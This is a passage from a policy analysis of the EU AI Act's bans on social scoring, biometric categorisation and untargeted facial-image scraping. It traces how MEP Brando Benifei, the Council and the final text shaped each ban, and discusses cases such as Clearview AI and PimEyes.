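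Benifei does not seem to have answered this objection directly, and his 2023 remarks on security suggest that he agreed with it. He comes closest to a reply in *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, written after the Act entered into force. He argued there that public bodies, including the police, must act even more responsibly than companies, because people cannot switch to a competitor and because the state has power over their freedom. He pointed to the fundamental rights impact assessment as a safeguard. In this assessment, an organisation considers the harm a high-risk system might do before it uses the system.

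His premise is sound, but it supports banning police emotion recognition at least as well as it supports requiring an impact assessment. The agency that wants to use the lie detector writes the assessment itself, and the duty to write one is among the high-risk duties that don't start until December 2027.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national and constitutional laws still protect people. A court could therefore stop the use of a lie detector at the border, but someone would first have to bring a case, and a traveller who has just been turned away is badly placed to do so.

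### Social scoring by companies

The social scoring ban caused less disagreement. The Commission's 2021 version covered only public authorities and those acting for them, and the Council's position of December 2022 extended it to private companies. Grady (2023) warned the following month that the extension would hurt consumers, in *Extending AI Act’s Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation.

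On 24 February 2023 the European Parliament's two co-rapporteurs circulated a compromise, obtained by Euractiv, that extended the social scoring ban to private entities. The committees approved the extension in May, and the European consumer organisation BEUC listed it among the results of the vote in its statement *MEPs push for improvement in AI legislation to protect consumers*. Benifei had asked for the extension in his own amendments in June 2022, before the governments settled their position, but he did not have to persuade them to accept it in the trilogues.

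The final Act keeps Parliament's extension of the social scoring ban to private actors. Presno Linera (2025), in *The prohibition of Artificial Intelligence systems that evaluate and classify people*, quotes the recital on scoring "by public or private actors". The Act also keeps two smaller changes from Parliament's mandate, which removed the word "trustworthiness" from the Commission's description of the banned scores and added scores for groups.

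Article 5(1)(c) covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal traits. A score is not illegal in itself. It has to lead to worse treatment, and that treatment has to meet at least one of two tests:

- it happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from;
- it is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

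A benefits office that scores claimants for fraud risk probably stays within the law if it uses their past claims and undeclared income to decide whose files to check, because the data comes from the same context and a file check is a mild consequence. It probably fails the first test if it also counts their social media posts or their children's school absences and investigates them as a result. The second test can apply even if the office uses only benefits data. For example, stopping a family's payments for months because a late form raised their score would be out of proportion to what they did.

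Ordinary credit scoring usually avoids the ban. A bank that checks someone's past loans before offering a new one is using financial data for a financial decision, and charging more to people who have often missed payments is roughly proportionate. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that credit scoring is high-risk unless it meets the conditions of the ban. It might meet them if a lender marked applicants down for their friends' political views, or if an employer used a credit score to reject a gardener. This weakens Grady's warning, at least for normal lending.

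Critics of welfare algorithms had the opposite worry. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023) cited investigations in France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Ireland which found that scoring systems disrupted people's access to social security and profiled them using stereotypes about poverty. Human Rights Watch feared that the wording then under negotiation would let such systems continue, and called for amendments.

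That fear seems largely justified. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, points out that European organisations already score people for creditworthiness, productivity at work, welfare fraud and terrorist risk, and that the Act is not intended to prohibit this. Claimants can still use the second test to argue against the harshest systems. But Rosamunde van Brakel, a Brussels academic interviewed by Investigate Europe, doubts that vulnerable people will often be able to complain, or will trust anyone to take their complaint seriously.

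### China, and Benifei's missing argument

According to Genicot, the ban on social scoring was explicitly inspired by China, which announced in 2014 that it would build a system to rate every citizen's behaviour. Grady calls it a myth that China is putting such a system into practice. Both can be right, because a government can announce a system without implementing it. Either way, the comparison with China does little to settle which scoring systems the law should ban in Europe.

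Tudorache, not Benifei, compared social scoring with China in the European Parliament debate of June 2023. He then said that public authorities should be accountable and transparent, "whether they distribute benefits or whether they enforce the law". He did not mention scoring by companies, so his argument fits the Commission's original ban better than the one Parliament was about to vote on.

Benifei does not appear to have made a detailed case for the ban on social scoring. In March 2021, he was one of 116 MEPs who asked the Commission to put fundamental rights first in its AI law. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, replied that it would "go further" than strict obligations where a use was clearly incompatible with those rights. Benifei cited the ban on social scoring, along with the others, as proof that the Commission had kept its word. The article in which he did so also warns that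 authoritarian regimes are setting illiberal standards, but it does not name China or connect the warning to scoring.

Benifei could have supported the ban on social scoring with better examples from Europe. In *La costruzione dell’AI Act*, Benifei (2025) recalls hearing from people whom opaque welfare algorithms had wrongly flagged as fraudsters. He uses their testimony to show that the Act had to deal with documented harms, without mentioning social scoring. His article on trustworthy AI also describes people who suffered from algorithms after applying for state support, but then argues for transparency and impact assessments.

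In public, Benifei has treated welfare scoring as something to regulate, but his 2022 amendment was much tougher. It seems to have dropped both tests, so the ban could have covered many of the fraud-scoring systems that European benefits offices still use.

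## Biometric categorisation and the scraping of facial images

Facial recognition identifies a person, while biometric categorisation only assigns a face to a group, which can do harm even if nobody is named. For example, a letting agency might run applicants' photos through software that guesses who is gay. An applicant may lose a flat over a trait he does not have if the guess is wrong, and a correct guess exposes something he may have kept private.

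To identify a stranger, a system has to compare the stranger's face with a database of known faces. A company can build one by untargeted scraping, copying photos from the web along with links to the pages where they appeared. A police database mostly holds photos of people the police have dealt with, but a scraped one can include anyone who has appeared in a photo online.

Parliament wanted to ban both practices. In the trilogues the governments accepted its scraping ban almost word for word but tried to rewrite the one on categorisation.

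### How the list of traits shrank

The European Parliament's mandate banned the sale and use of systems that categorise people by "sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". Its recital listed race and ethnic origin, religion, disability, gender and gender identity, sexual and political orientation, and migration or citizenship status. It also covered the other grounds of discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the sensitive categories in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. These include age, language, health and trade union membership.

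The mandate exempted only approved therapeutic uses to which the patient or a legal guardian had given specific informed consent. Henning describes this exemption too broadly, as allowing categorisation whenever people agreed beforehand. An employer, for example, could not have avoided the ban by having job applicants sign a consent form.

The Council's text for the final trilogue had a shorter list: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sexual life or orientation. It banned the use of such systems but not their sale. It also allowed categorisation by any of these traits if the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat and the processing was necessary to establish that link. A drafting note gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. The exception did not mention the police, so a private security firm might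 have relied on it too.

The early reports that Parliament had won on this point, which Henning's article cited just after the deal, were only half right. Article 5(1)(g) of the final Act bans sale as well as use and drops the exception for traits linked to a crime. But it keeps the Council's short list, which is closed, so a regulator can't add to it by analogy.

The Act dropped gender, gender identity, migration or citizenship status, disability, age, language and health. It also dropped the term ethnic origin, but the ban probably still covers it, since the Bundesnetzagentur's summary refers to ethnicity where the Act refers to race. The mandate had also covered "biometric-based data", meaning bodily signals such as gait or typing rhythm that may not identify anyone. The Act dropped that term but defines biometric data broadly enough to include most of the same signals.

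The loss of gender from the ban probably matters most. A women-only gym could install a door camera that classifies visitors by whether they look female, and turn away a trans member or a woman with short hair, without breaking Article 5. But the Act's high-risk list covers categorisation by protected traits in general, so the gym's supplier would have duties from December 2027. Discrimination law might help the member sooner.

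The Bundesnetzagentur gives examples from advertising. A social network may not target adverts at users by guessing their sexual orientation from their photos. A display that picks adverts by the viewer's apparent age or gender also performs biometric categorisation, but the ban does not cover either trait.

The ban applies only where a system categorises people individually, so it does not cover assessing a group as a whole without categorising its individual members. A feature that is a necessary technical part of another commercial service does not count as biometric categorisation, so the ban also does not cover filters that let shoppers preview a product on their own face.

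### France's request about badges

On 24 November 2023, two weeks before the deal, the French government sent the Council a document, which Investigate Europe obtained. In it, France called it "very important" to keep searches possible for people who show their faith or politics, for instance through a badge or other accessory, if they take part in violent extremism or pose a terrorist threat.

Suppose members of a religious extremist group attack a bookshop during a street festival, and the police have hours of footage. The police could use software to find everyone who wore the group's badge. They could also use it to label each face in the crowd with a likely religion, and then look more closely at people labelled with one religion.

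| What the police want to do | Parliament's mandate | Council's trilogue text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the footage for the badge | Probably legal | Legal | Legal |
| Sort the crowd by religion inferred from faces, to investigate the attack | Banned | Probably legal | Disputed, probably banned |
| Sort the crowd at an ordinary festival in the same way | Banned | Banned | Disputed, probably banned |

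Software that looks for a badge's shape and colours uses no biometric data, because a badge is not part of anyone's body, and all three texts concern categorisation from biometric data. If France only wanted to search for badges, even Parliament's version probably allowed it. France may have feared a broader reading, or it may have chosen a mild example to support a wider exception. The Council's text was wider than the example, because it would have let police infer religion from people's faces.

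A beard is a harder case than a badge or a headscarf because it is part of the face, not an accessory. Software that finds bearded men in footage sorts them by a physical feature, as it might by hair colour. If it then labels them as Muslims, it infers their religion from biometric data, which is what the ban is about.

France's condition that the person must already be involved in extremism also protects fewer people than it seems to. To find one extremist in a crowd, the software has to examine everyone in it, including people who wear a similar badge for harmless reasons. To identify the wearer, the police would also need facial recognition, which has its own rules.

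### Whether the ban binds the police

The dispute over the final Act comes from the end of Article 5(1)(g). It exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images, and then adds "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement".

On its own, that phrase seems to exempt police completely. *As of February 2025* (2025), a guide to the bans by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and campaign group, states that this ban does not apply to law enforcement authorities. Investigate Europe goes further and writes that police will be free to use the systems, collect image data on any individual and buy data from private companies.

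The Bundesnetzagentur reads the exemption more narrowly. Its summary lists law enforcement as one of the areas in which people may label or filter lawfully acquired data. Recital 30 of the Act supports this reading, since its example of permitted police use is sorting images by hair or eye colour. On this view, police still may not use software to infer a person's religion from the images.

Two other parts of the Act support the narrow reading. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the limits on biometric categorisation by police are based on the EU's treaty powers over data protection, whereas most of the other bans are based on its powers over the internal market. The Act also exempts Ireland and Denmark, which have opt-outs from EU rules on policing, from this ban for police work. Neither provision would make much sense if the police were exempt everywhere. The narrow reading is therefore probably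 correct, but the drafting is poor enough that a police force could argue the opposite in good faith until a court decides.

ARTICLE 19's *EU* (2024), a statement on Parliament's final vote, is weaker evidence for the critics than its phrase "dangerous loopholes for law enforcement uses" suggests. The phrase refers to the exceptions for live facial recognition, and the statement does not mention categorisation.

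Even if the critics are right about Article 5, other laws still apply. The lawyer Anton Ekker made this point to Investigate Europe about the Act's exceptions in general. For instance, the Future of Privacy Forum explains that the EU's directive on data protection in policing lets police process biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary, with safeguards and a basis in EU or national law.

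A case from Austria shows that such laws can work. According to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by the digital rights group epicenter.works, police compared a photo from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The group complained, and the data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. The case concerned identification, but the authority could presumably examine a search by inferred religion in the same way.

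The case also illustrates an objection that the Brussels academic Rosamunde van Brakel raised with Investigate Europe, that oversight mostly starts only after the violation. The ruling came after the search, and an organised group had to bring the complaint. National law is also an uncertain safeguard because a government that wants the police to have these tools can ask its parliament to authorise them. Constitutional rights would still limit what that parliament could allow, but a ban in EU law would settle the matter earlier and for every member state.

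### What counts as untargeted scraping

Parliament's mandate banned AI systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the web or CCTV. The Council's text repeated this and added only "in line with EU data protection law", in square brackets. The effect of this addition is unclear, but it might have let a company or a police force argue that scraping was legal if it respected data protection law. The final Article 5(1)(e) omits the phrase and follows Parliament's wording almost exactly.

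The final ban covers scraping from the whole internet, whereas Benifei's amendment mentioned only social media. But his amendment would have banned building any biometric database this way, and the Act covers only faces. A company may therefore still scrape recordings of people's voices without breaching Article 5.

The Commission's guidelines compare untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner because it takes in everything rather than focusing on particular people. If detectives collect online photos of one missing teenager, or of the members of a known gang, the scraping is targeted and the ban does not apply. If one tool does both kinds of scraping, only the untargeted part is illegal.

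The guidelines also treat scraping as untargeted even when the scraper obeys websites' machine-readable requests not to be scraped. They state that people who post their own picture on social media have not agreed to appear in a facial recognition database. The ban applies even if the database is not used only for facial recognition, as long as it can be used for that.

The ban covers neither scraping without AI nor collecting faces to train a model that generates pictures of fictitious people. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that copyright and data protection law may still apply to the training.

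Unlike the ban on live facial recognition, the scraping ban has no exception for police. Its weakness is that it covers creating and expanding a database but apparently not searching an existing one. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap for police who use databases scraped before the ban, and leaves open whether they may use one built outside the EU. In 2022 Benifei proposed banning police use of private facial recognition databases, which would have closed most of this gap.

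The gap should shrink over time, because the owner of an old database can't lawfully add new photos by the same method. But many adults' faces change slowly, so an old database could remain useful for years.

### Clearview AI and PimEyes

AlgorithmWatch names Clearview AI and PimEyes as examples of what the scraping ban covers. Clearview AI, an American firm, sells police a search engine for faces it has collected from the web. PimEyes offers a similar search to anyone who pays.

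Data protection authorities had acted against Clearview before the AI Act's bans applied. Italy fined it EUR 20 million in February 2022 and ordered it to delete its data on people in Italy. France fined it the same amount that October, and the Netherlands fined it EUR 30 million in September 2024. All three relied on the GDPR, so untargeted scraping was already illegal in practice. The AI Act mainly makes such cases easier to prove, since a regulator does not have to weigh a company's interests against people's privacy.

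Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview was still contesting a UK fine in October 2026. The AI Act does not cover the United Kingdom. The company argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, and that an order to delete data could end its business.

For a company like Clearview, the GDPR may reach further than the new ban. AlgorithmWatch notes that the AI Act's prohibitions apply only to systems that companies sell in the EU or that people use there. If Clearview scraped Europeans' photos from servers in the United States and sold searches only to American police, it might not breach Article 5. Parliament's mandate had called for a ban on exporting prohibited systems, but a European company may still sell a scraping tool to customers abroad.

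PimEyes can't make that argument, because it sells subscriptions in Germany. According to Köver's *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (2026), a subscription costs EUR 32.90 a month and allows up to 75 searches a day. A user uploads one photo, and the service measures the face, compares it with billions of others and returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages often reveal a name, an employer or a home town. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warns that this invites stalking and intimidation.

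Köver thinks PimEyes very likely relies on the banned technology, but the service was still online in October 2026. Germany had named the Bundesnetzagentur as its AI Act regulator only that summer, about a year after the bans became enforceable. The agency had received one complaint about PimEyes. It can investigate without a complaint, but it told Köver that it does not comment on planned or current proceedings. An investigation may be under way, but no authority is known to have acted against PimEyes under the new ban.

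### Benifei's reasons

Benifei does not appear to have made a separate public case for either ban. In his June 2023 speech, he only listed them among Parliament's improvements. Parliament as a whole argued in the recitals of its mandate that categorisation violates human dignity and carries a great risk of discrimination, and that scraping adds to the feeling of mass surveillance and can grossly violate privacy.

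The cross-party event on biometric mass surveillance that Benifei co-hosted would have been a natural place for him to say more. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* refers to negotiations coming to a close, but quotes Benifei as still promising to do his best for a complete ban in Parliament. The event therefore probably took place before Parliament adopted its mandate in June 2023, not during the trilogues.

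Benifei spoke there about recognising individuals. He said that the Commission's ban left out private spaces and recognition from recorded footage, and that it had exceptions for some criminal investigations. He argued that Parliament had to be "very comprehensive" because the Council had a very different stance. He also wanted a public debate to show people what MEPs were defending them against, which he called "control and fake security pushed by the governments". Other speakers asked for a ban on gender categorisation, but he does not mention categorisation or scraping in his quoted remarks.

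Part of what Benifei said is still relevant to both. The need to ask for a lot when the other side will offer little could help explain the mandate's long list of traits, although he did not say so. His worry about recorded footage is also a good argument for the scraping ban, because police with only their own files can identify far fewer of the people in a recording. The complaint about governments fits France's request better than it fits PimEyes, whose customers include private individuals looking for someone they have only seen in a photo.
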